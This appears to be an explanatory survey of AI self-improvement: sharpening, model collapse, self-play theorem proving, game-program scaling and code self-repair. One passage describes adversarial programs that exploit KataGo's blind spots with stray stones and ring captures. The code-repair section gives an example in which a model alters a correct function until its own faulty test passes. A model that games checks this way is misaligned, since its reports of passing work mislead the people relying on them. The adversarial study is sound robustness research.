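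A model doesn't automatically give its most probable answer, because it writes one fragment at a time. Suppose it starts with A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues the same way. Picking the more probable fragment at each step produces an answer that starts with A, although the answer that starts with B is twice as probable. Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Huang and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty is one source of a model's "hidden knowledge", and that training can make such knowledge easier to reach.

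They also prove a limit on methods that learn only by drawing answers and reading off their probabilities. In the worst case, the number of draws such a method needs grows at least in proportion to C, the average over problems of 1 divided by the probability that the model gives its own top-rated answer. If that probability is 1 in 50 on every problem, C is 50. For long answers C can be extremely large, which makes sharpening impractical. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid needing so many draws, but only if the class of models has a suitable mathematical structure.

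These results assume that the model can represent the sharpened version of itself. Sharpening also helps only if the model's most probable answers are good. Huang and colleagues tested this second assumption with seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable. This often beat choosing the most likely fragment of text at each step. But even perfect sharpening stops producing changes once the model always gives its top-rated answer.

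### The objection that a closed system cannot create information

The "ChatGPT-Zero" objection has a formal counterpart in information theory, called the data-processing inequality. Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is the text a model learned from, and Z is anything the model later computes from Y without looking at the world again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if no text in Y gives any clue to the height of a certain mountain, the model can write about that mountain for a thousand years without learning its height. A proof checker doesn't get round the inequality, because its verdict follows entirely from the proof and the rules of logic.

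Traditional information theory assumes unlimited computing power. The number 8,633 determines its factors, 89 and 97, so finding them adds no information by this measure, but someone who needs the factors still has to compute them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AlphaZero. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, and together they determine everything the program will learn, apart from some random numbers. By traditional measures, a trained AlphaZero contains almost no information beyond its rules and algorithm, yet it plays better than any human. Similarly, mathematicians prove new theorems from the same axioms.

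Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computation could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn that certain patterns, such as "gliders", move across the grid in predictable ways. The limited observer has then learned something useful that isn't written in the rules.

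This answers the objection well when the facts a learner needs already follow from what it has, as in chess and formal proof. It doesn't help with the mountain, or with what the staff want from a booking system. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the idea to models that write their own training problems. The problems must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. A thousand sums like 1 + 1 = 2 contain one pattern, which the model learns almost at once. A well-encrypted message has structure too, but a model without the key can't distinguish it from noise.

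Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turn this into a measurement that researchers can make during training. They fit a small language model to one round's questions and answers, then check how much worse it predicts the next round's. If the fit is exact, the difference equals the change in entropy, or unpredictability, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In one 15-round run, this measure reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4 before eventually declining. But random text is also hard to predict, so by this measure a model that started to write nonsense could appear to be producing new information.

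### Repeated training on accepted work

A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can collapse, losing quality or variety, and generating more output doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a new model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the original model had trained on, still performed worse than the original. When a good enough scorer selected the examples, the new model outperformed the original. The paper's theory predicts a sharp threshold in scorer quality between these outcomes, and one appeared in the experiment.

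Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study many rounds of filtering in linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data. The model fits a line to some real data and uses it to generate new points. A scorer accepts the points that lie close enough to its own estimate of the line, and the model fits a new line to those. Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model's line approaches the scorer's line, whether or not that line is correct.

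Suppose the true slope is 2, the scorer's slope is 2.1, and the model's slope starts at 1.7. For simplicity, assume there is no random noise and each round halves the gap between the model's slope and the scorer's.

| Round | Model's slope | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| Many | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, although the scorer hasn't changed. It still finishes closer to the truth than it began, but if it had started at 2.02, it would have finished further away. A stricter scorer, which accepts fewer points, gets the model to the same place sooner.

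With real data, filtering also produces early gains by removing some of the random error in the model's first estimate, but it adds the scorer's own bias. The model improves as long as the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. Without a filter, nothing pulls the line in a particular direction, so extra data can keep the error from growing but can't reduce it.

Yi and colleagues saw the same early gains and plateau in an image generator. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly had it generate more and retrained it on the 10% that a scorer rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its error on a standard measure of image quality was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real digits. The best scorer had learned from those 60,000 real images, so the generator was gaining information about them indirectly. The experiment therefore provides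 little evidence about a model that grades itself.

Even a perfect scorer doesn't produce unlimited improvement here, because the task is fixed. If the scorer's slope is exactly 2, the model approaches 2 and then has nothing further to learn.

### When the number of proved theorems can keep growing

Unlimited improvement therefore needs new tasks. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which a system that writes its own theorems can prove exponentially more of them over time. They treat all theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems are linked if every model in the class being studied has a similar chance of proving either one. The system has a solver, which proves theorems, and a proposer, which starts from a theorem with a known proof and follows a random link to a neighbouring theorem.

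Each round works as follows:

1. The solver trains on theorems with known proofs, until it can prove nearly all of them with at least some fixed probability q. The exceptions make up at most a share ε of the training theorems.
2. The proposer moves from these theorems to their neighbours. A link allows the chance of success to drop by at most q/2, so the solver can still prove most of the neighbours with probability q/2 or better.
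3. The solver makes several attempts at each neighbour, and a proof checker picks out any valid proof. If q is 50%, ten attempts at 25% each will succeed at least once about 94% of the time.
4. The newly proved theorems become the training set for the next round.

This isn't yet enough for exponential growth, because the proposer might keep returning to theorems that the solver already knows. Chen and Li therefore require the network to be well connected. For any finite set of theorems, count the links that lead out of the set, and separately add up the number of links at each theorem in it. The first number must be at least 1/κ of the second, where κ is a constant that doesn't depend on the set. With a high probability that the system's designer can choose, the number of theorems the solver can prove after k rounds is then at least a constant times

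((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2k)

This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). For example, if the network is an endless tree in which every theorem has four neighbours, κ can be 2 and the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. If a solver fails on 5% of its training theorems, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If it fails on more than 12.5%, the guarantee no longer holds.

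The theorem depends on the network's shape as well as the solver's skill. Suppose each sum in the series 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on links only to the one before and the one after. At most two links lead to new sums, however many consecutive sums the solver has proved. As the set grows, those two links become a smaller fraction of the total, so no constant κ works and the theorem doesn't apply.

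The number of theorems could grow exponentially and still add little of value, because the new ones may be needlessly complicated versions of the old. Chen and Li note that experimental systems have had this problem. They suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of something the solver can prove, and they design a proposer that favours moves into less familiar parts of the network. For one special family of networks, made of tightly linked clusters, they prove that this proposer spreads out within a certain number of steps, far fewer than the number guaranteed for random moves. Their approach rewards variety, which is probably better than rewarding quantity alone, but it doesn't identify which theorems mathematicians would care about.

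### Where real systems differ from the assumptions

Most working agents are open systems. They search the web, install software other people wrote, and receive new tests from the engineers who run them. The data-processing inequality limits what an agent can learn between these contacts, but not what it can learn in total. For the same reason, an open system that keeps improving does not show that a closed one could.

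The results on sharpening and self-grading apply to a model whose only scorer is itself, so the plateau after two or three rounds may not apply to an agent with a compiler or a proof checker. The accepted-work formula covers such agents, but it treats the false-positive rate as fixed, and training on wrong programs that the scorer accepts can raise that rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore recommends remeasuring a scorer's error rates whenever the model that produces the work changes.

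Yi and colleagues assume that there is one true answer for the model to approach, as there is when fitting a line. They acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for natural language. Their theorem also assumes that the scorer stays the same, so it doesn't apply when engineers repair the tests between rounds.

Chen and Li assume that the system can always find a theorem's neighbours, and that training keeps working however many theorems it has to cover. Their proposer doesn't take into account how hard a theorem is for the current solver. It also starts from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to suggest "X implies Z", as mathematicians routinely do. Most importantly, their result depends on theorems being well connected, and they don't prove that this is true of real mathematics. If an agent starts in a cluster with few links to the rest,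 it may spend a very long time proving variations on theorems it has already proved.

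## The long record of game programs

Programs have been improving at chess, Go and checkers for decades, and researchers usually measure their progress with the Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the system for human tournaments. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how a match between them will go:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

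R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A leads by 100 points, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A could reach that score over 100 games by winning 64 and losing 36, or by winning 28 and drawing 72. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same. A rating of 3,800 therefore doesn't show how far a program is from perfect play. Ratings also can't represent cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors, all three would get the same rating, which predicts even matches, but the same player would win every match between any two of them.

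### How strength grows with computation

Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's rating over 700,000 training steps, each of which adjusted the network using 4,096 positions. In chess, it went from random moves to champion level in about 300,000 steps, when it overtook Stockfish. At the end of training it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, so the last 400,000 steps added about 100 points. This may overstate the later gain, because the rating games allowed one second per move and the match allowed a minute, and extra thinking time helped AlphaZero more than it helped Stockfish.

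After 165,000 training steps, AlphaZero was stronger at Go than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It finished about 70 Elo points ahead of the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In a separate 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose steeply for the first few days and slowly after that.

A curve like this can flatten because the player is close to perfect, because its network is too small to learn more, or because most games end in draws, which compresses the ratings. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs to know where perfect play lies on the rating scale.

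Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, picked a game where that is possible. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero and rated every other player relative to it. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games.

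Strength followed an S-shaped curve on every board. With very little computation, a network played no better than at random. Then the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, until it levelled off at zero. On the rising part, doubling the computation adds about 150 points, which gives an expected score of 70%. Jones rounds this to winning two games in three, and notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. Perhaps training amounts to sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

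Reaching perfect play also took about seven times as much computation for each row and column added to the board. On the 9×9 board it took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued beyond the sizes Jones tested, an 11×11 board would take about six days and a 13×13 board about ten months. More training could partly replace computation during play. With ten times as much training, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much searching in each game.

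Other games show a pattern similar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that AlphaZero's strength follows a power law in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, although in some cases only over part of the range. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of Elo points.

### Stockfish and its volunteers

Those training runs lasted hours or weeks, but volunteers have been improving the open-source program Stockfish for well over a decade. They write the changes and lend the computers that test them, as Stockfish's *get involved* page describes. The testing system, Fishtest, plays each changed version against the current one, and a change has to win its match to be added. Contributors must submit each idea as a separate test, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*.

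Most changes have such small effects that a match of fixed length would be either too short to detect them or wastefully long. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest therefore uses a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in and stops when they are conclusive. A typical test compares the hypothesis that a change gains nothing with the hypothesis that it gains two points on a normalised Elo scale. The match ends once the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other.

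Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026) records a change in which a contributor replaced a fixed number in Stockfish's search with numbers that vary with search depth. The change passed its first test after 677,344 games, with 175,301 wins, 174,041 losses and 328,002 draws. The gain was about 0.65 Elo points, or a net gain of one win per 540 games, which is too small for a human judge to detect by watching the program play.

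Enough of these small changes add up to a new release every year or so:

| Release | Compared with | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 16 | 15 | Up to 50 | Up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | 16 | Up to 46 | Up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 17 | Up to 20 | Nearly 2 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | 17 | Up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | 18 | Up to 44 | More than 3 |

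A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped, so that neither program benefits from a lopsided start.

The size of these seemingly steady gains depends on the openings. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 17 leads version 14 by 164 points when games start from unbalanced positions, but by only 72 from balanced ones. The extra thinking time the older version needs to keep up depends less on the openings. Version 14 needs about six times as long in fast games and about 16 times as long in slower ones. By this measure, Stockfish is still making substantial progress. However, the program gains less from each additional move it looks ahead. Looking nine moves ahead instead of eight (counting each side's move separately) gains 186 points, while looking 18 ahead instead of 17 gains 52.

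Stockfish, the strongest chess program, improves without human feedback in the sense that nobody rates its moves. But people propose the changes, and an automatic match decides which ones stay. Some of the largest gains come from people's ideas about which inputs its neural network should receive. For version 18, contributors added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. For version 19, they removed the redundant ones and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns. Stockfish also benefits from self-play, because its network trains on hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source self-play program modelled on AlphaZero.

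### Draws and perfect play

The choice of openings matters so much because the best programs rarely lose from a fair start. *scct unofficial 5* (2026), a hobbyist's tournament, rated Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 17 three points apart, with a margin of error of five. Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its 1,176 games. Pohl, who runs a rating list for chess programs, uses openings that favour White. Even so, 49.5% of 120,000 games between leading programs ended in draws, while White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%. Balanced openings no longer distinguish the leading programs well, so people choose harder starting positions.

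In any game with a finite number of positions, no chance and no hidden information, each position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly. In principle, a computer can work this out backwards from the final positions, but chess has far too many positions for this. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, so no successor to Samuel's program will beat a perfect opponent, however much it trains.

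Go on a 9×9 board may be close to a similar result. A 2026 update to a collection of opening lines analysed by KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, made the collection about 70% larger. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines KataGo had already judged to be draws stayed draws, although the evaluations of some other lines changed a lot. This stability doesn't prove that those lines are draws, since the program may repeat the same error.

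Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play on the full 19×19 board, but handicap games give some idea of its lead over people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). He started each game with two extra stones, a lead worth about 17 points of territory. He also had the advantage of five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Professionals used to guess that they would need about three stones against a perfect player. If that guess is roughly right, KataGo has already closed much of the gap between top professionals and perfect play, but three games are weak evidence.

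A program can also be very strong without being perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested AlphaZero's method on Connect Four, for which a solver can find the best move in any position. Over 60 games, the trained networks chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one error in every game, usually within the first two moves. On positions reached by random moves, they chose a best move only 59% of the time. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because they count a winning move as an error if a quicker win was available. But in one game that the researchers followed move by move, the program's position repeatedly shifted between winning, drawn and losing.

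Kong and colleagues also tested Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program found a winning move whenever there was one. On a 10×11 board, it found one only 47% of the time. When they added the solver's best moves to the training targets, the program played all 60 of its games on that board perfectly. Its Connect Four play improved only to 85%, still with no perfect game. The network could evidently represent perfect play on the 10×11 Chomp board, but it didn't learn to play perfectly from self-play alone. Jones's networks did match perfect play in Hex, so the outcome depends on the game and probably on the amount of training.

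### Amateurs beat the programs that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that the errors remaining in a superhuman program need not be rare or hard to find. They trained an adversary, a second program, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary began with random weights, it first faced early versions of KataGo that did no searching, then later and stronger ones.

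The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It left a few stray stones in areas that KataGo had effectively won. KataGo treated the game as over and passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so KataGo lost.

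Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. The attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. At 10 million simulations per move, the adversary still won 72%.

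The adversary plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot describe this rock-paper-scissors pattern. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had tried one of them already. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. More positions followed as online players found new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Both repairs worked well against the attacks that KataGo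 had seen. New attacks still succeeded, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, adds the result for one of them with deeper search:

| KataGo version | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
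| May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

KataGo needs only about 64 simulations per move to be superhuman. In the "gift" attack, it needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% as much computation as the version of KataGo it beat. The repairs made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply, but KataGo still didn't learn the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured, which people learn quickly.

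For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the design that language models use. Ring attacks beat this version too, which rules out the convolutional design as the cause and leaves self-play as a likely one. In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself that misjudges rings in the same way. Neither copy exploits the error, so the training games rarely contain the positions that would correct it. In Schaul's terms, this is a failure of coverage, since the rules of Go gave the correct result in every game that was played.

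*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes several attempts to widen coverage by starting self-play from unusual positions. KataGo starts some games after a few random moves, or from altered positions taken from earlier games. Another system, Go-Exploit, starts from an archive of positions that it reached in play or considered during search, and it learned faster and played better than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. This variety probably helps, but it didn't protect KataGo, which was already using varied starting positions when Wang and colleagues attacked it. A random change to a familiar game is unlikely to produce a large ring with a losing fight around it, but an opponent that gains from finding such positions is much more likely to reach one.

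### Which meaning of "indefinitely" fits the record

Game programs show that a self-improvement loop can surpass human level without anyone rating its moves. But the ring attack shows that superhuman results against normal opponents don't guarantee good moves in every position. There is also good evidence that improvement continues as long as someone adds computation, at least until play is close to perfect. In Hex, however, every 500 points requires ten times the computation, and Stockfish's progress has also depended on a steady supply of human ideas.

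There is weaker evidence that a loop will reach the best possible play. Jones's networks did so on small Hex boards, but Kong and colleagues' networks did not in Connect Four, which a solver can play perfectly. No single game allows unlimited improvement, so a program could keep learning only by moving to larger boards or new games, and people chose the games in all of these experiments.

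## Experiments in which a model tests and repairs its own code

Game-playing programs improve by training over millions of games. A language model can also use feedback within a single task, by running the code it has just written and revising it. In most of the experiments below, the model's weights stay fixed, so any gain comes from the feedback rather than from training.

### One round of repair

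The median function from the first section shows how a round works:

1. The model reads the task and writes a program, such as the draft that returns the middle element of the unsorted list.
2. Ordinary software compiles the program and runs it on the tests. It returns a compiler error, a crash report or a failed test, such as "input `[2,1,3]`, expected 2, got 1".
3. The model writes an explanation of the failure, for instance that the function never sorts the list.
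4. The model gets the task, the old program, the error message and the explanation, and writes a new version.

The rounds continue until the program passes or reaches a limit on attempts.

A person or the model itself may have written the tests. The model can also skip running them and criticise its program just by reading it.

### The first systems

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of these systems, used tests to choose among programs but did not repair them. The same model wrote 100 programs for each problem and the tests for them. Because some of the tests were bound to be wrong, CodeT also scores programs by how well they agree. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, where the task is to square a number, two programs that pass the same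 three tests score 6 and a lone program that passes four tests scores 4, so CodeT submits one of the pair.

With Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. For 92.1% of the problems, at least one of the 100 programs was correct, so CodeT achieved about two-fifths of the gain a perfect scorer would have achieved. The method assumes that wrong programs tend to differ from one another. If most of a model's functions for computing a median and most of its tests made the same mistake about even-length lists, CodeT would choose an incorrect function.

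In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes up to six tests and runs its program on them. After a failure, the agent writes a short note about what went wrong and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. With GPT-4, this raised the HumanEval score from 80% to 91%, but on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%.

The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. The agent stopped working on a program once it passed all the agent's own tests, but 1.4% of these programs on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP were wrong. Of the programs that failed at least one test, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct.

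Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with no repair and 68% with both tests and notes. With tests alone it stayed at 60%, and with notes alone it fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was finished and made harmful changes. Eight percentage points is only four problems here, so these differences are suggestive at best.

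Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, relied on tests supplied with the problems. Their method, Self-Debug, has the model explain its program in words and compare the explanation with the task, much as some programmers find bugs by explaining their code to a rubber duck. They also measured what happened when the model explained its code but couldn't run it:

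| GPT-4's task | First draft | Repair without running code | Repair with given tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating C++ into Python | 77.3% | 78.0% | 90.4% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 72.8% | 76.0% | 80.4% |

The MBPP gain is the stronger evidence, because the model saw only one of the three tests that determined its score. In the translation task, the model repaired its code using the same ten tests that determined its score. Self-Debug allowed ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

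### Repair or a fresh start

Each repair uses computation that could have produced a new draft. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two uses with equal computation, on 300 programming challenges with a full set of tests. When GPT-4 wrote 10 drafts and repaired each failed draft once, for up to 20 programs in all, its success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh drafts. When it wrote 2 drafts and repaired each up to 10 times, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh drafts. Varied first drafts helped more than many repairs, probably because they made it more likely that one draft was nearly right.

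Self-Debug's results look more favourable to repair. On a set of database queries, repairing a single draft worked as well as generating 16 drafts. But these queries came without tests, so the researchers chose among the 16 by taking the most common result. Olausson and colleagues had tests that could identify a single correct draft among incorrect ones, which makes extra drafts much more useful.

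Olausson and colleagues also had people, instead of GPT-4, explain what was wrong with GPT-4's programs. The share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 still wrote the repairs, so its main weakness was diagnosing the fault. The explanations were human feedback in the strict sense, since each concerned a particular program.

Repairs also become less effective from round to round. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes this decline as exponential. For example, if the first repair fixed 40% of faulty programs, the second fixed 20% of those that remained, and the rate kept halving, five rounds would fix 60% of the programs and an unlimited number would fix only 61%.

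One remedy is to delete the conversation and start again from the original problem statement. *The Debugging Decay Index* calculates when each model should do this within a budget of six attempts. The idea is that a long record of failed repairs keeps the model working on the same bad approach. Restarting gets the model away from that approach, but because the same model writes the new draft, this helps only if the model sometimes solves the problem.

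### Criticism without running anything

Models do much worse when they have to judge their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model decided for itself, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell without the correct answers, from 95.5% to 89.0%.

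The rise to 89.7% is weak evidence of self-correction, because the experiment used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Each question has five options, and guessing among those not yet tried would have raised accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On school mathematics, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another of their tests, an earlier study's gain from self-correction disappeared when the first prompt included all the instructions. The model in the earlier study had improved its answer because the request for a revision stated the task more fully.

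The ten-round test of self-criticism described in the first section, which Chen, Wang and Qu summarise in their survey, comes from *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025). DeVilling ran 144 sequences with three small models from 2024, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the sequences, the model only reread and revised its previous answer. Edit distance, roughly the share of the text that changed, fell by 55%, from an average of 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven.

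As their changes got smaller, the models were mostly settling on the answers they already had rather than correcting them, since accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly. In the other sequences, the models received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a verified fact. The amount of change then rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. The check therefore affected the text, but this measure doesn't show whether it made the answers more accurate. DeVilling calls the decline in changes a structural limit of such models, which is a broad conclusion to draw from three small ones.

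Researchers have largely moved away from pure self-criticism. Chen, Wang and Qu find that almost every new system in their survey bases its criticism on something external, such as running code or looking up a fact. Pure self-criticism still has some value when the task includes explicit requirements the model can check, such as a list of points an answer must cover.

A model can also learn to predict what a program will do without running it. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used such predictions in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* to choose among a model's own solutions to competition problems. This improved accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, close to the gain from running the programs. But the models had first trained on tens of millions of descriptions of real program runs, so they still depended on earlier execution.

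### How a wrong test spoils a correct program

Self-written tests seem to let a model benefit from running its code without a person having to write anything. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They point out that Reflexion had checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them, which could protect correct programs from bad repairs. In their own experiment, each model wrote ten tests per problem and repaired its programs without the hidden-test check. The table gives the share of problems solved after two rounds of repair on a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests as the original.

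| Model | First draft | Given tests | Self-written tests | Self-written inputs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Every model's results improved when it was given tests and declined when it wrote its own. On easy problems like these, self-written tests may be worse than no tests, since in Self-Debug, GPT-4 improved slightly just by rereading its code. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and problems.

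Suppose a model has written a correct median function, which returns 2.5 for `[1,2,3,4]`. The model then writes a test that wrongly expects 3. The test fails, and the error message reads "expected 3, got 2.5". Suppose also that the loop lets the model change only the program, so no correct program can pass. The model changes the function to return the upper of the two middle values instead of their average, every test passes, and the loop stops with a wrong program.

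Faulty test suites are common because one wrong expected output is enough to make a correct program fail. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were correct, but only 59% of its test suites were entirely correct. For the other 41% of problems, a correct program would fail at least one test. A model can still keep the program if it recognises that the test is wrong, but that requires the understanding of the task that it lacked when it wrote the test.

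Whether repair helps overall depends on how many programs are already correct. If the first drafts are correct with probability p, and a round fixes a share r of the wrong programs and breaks a share b of the correct ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pb

With r = 30% and b = 10%, a model that starts at 40% gains 14 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 6. The break-even point is 75%. This is one reason better models don't automatically benefit more. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best first drafts in the table, lost the most.

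GPT-4o's results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, fit this account. Repairing its code using tests it wrote itself raised its score on medium problems from 33.1% to 38.3%, but lowered it on easy ones from 89.3% to 87.4%. Difficulty isn't the only factor, though, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fell at every difficulty level.

Less detailed feedback can do less damage. When Chen, Tao and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet only that its program had failed, without the wrong expected value, its score in the HumanEval experiment fell to 86.6% instead of 79.3%. The last column of the table shows results when the model saw how the program's variables changed as it ran on the self-written inputs, but not the expected outputs or whether the program had passed. This mostly avoided the losses and sometimes produced small gains. Choosing a valid input is easier than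 predicting the right output, and the variables' values come from an actual run.

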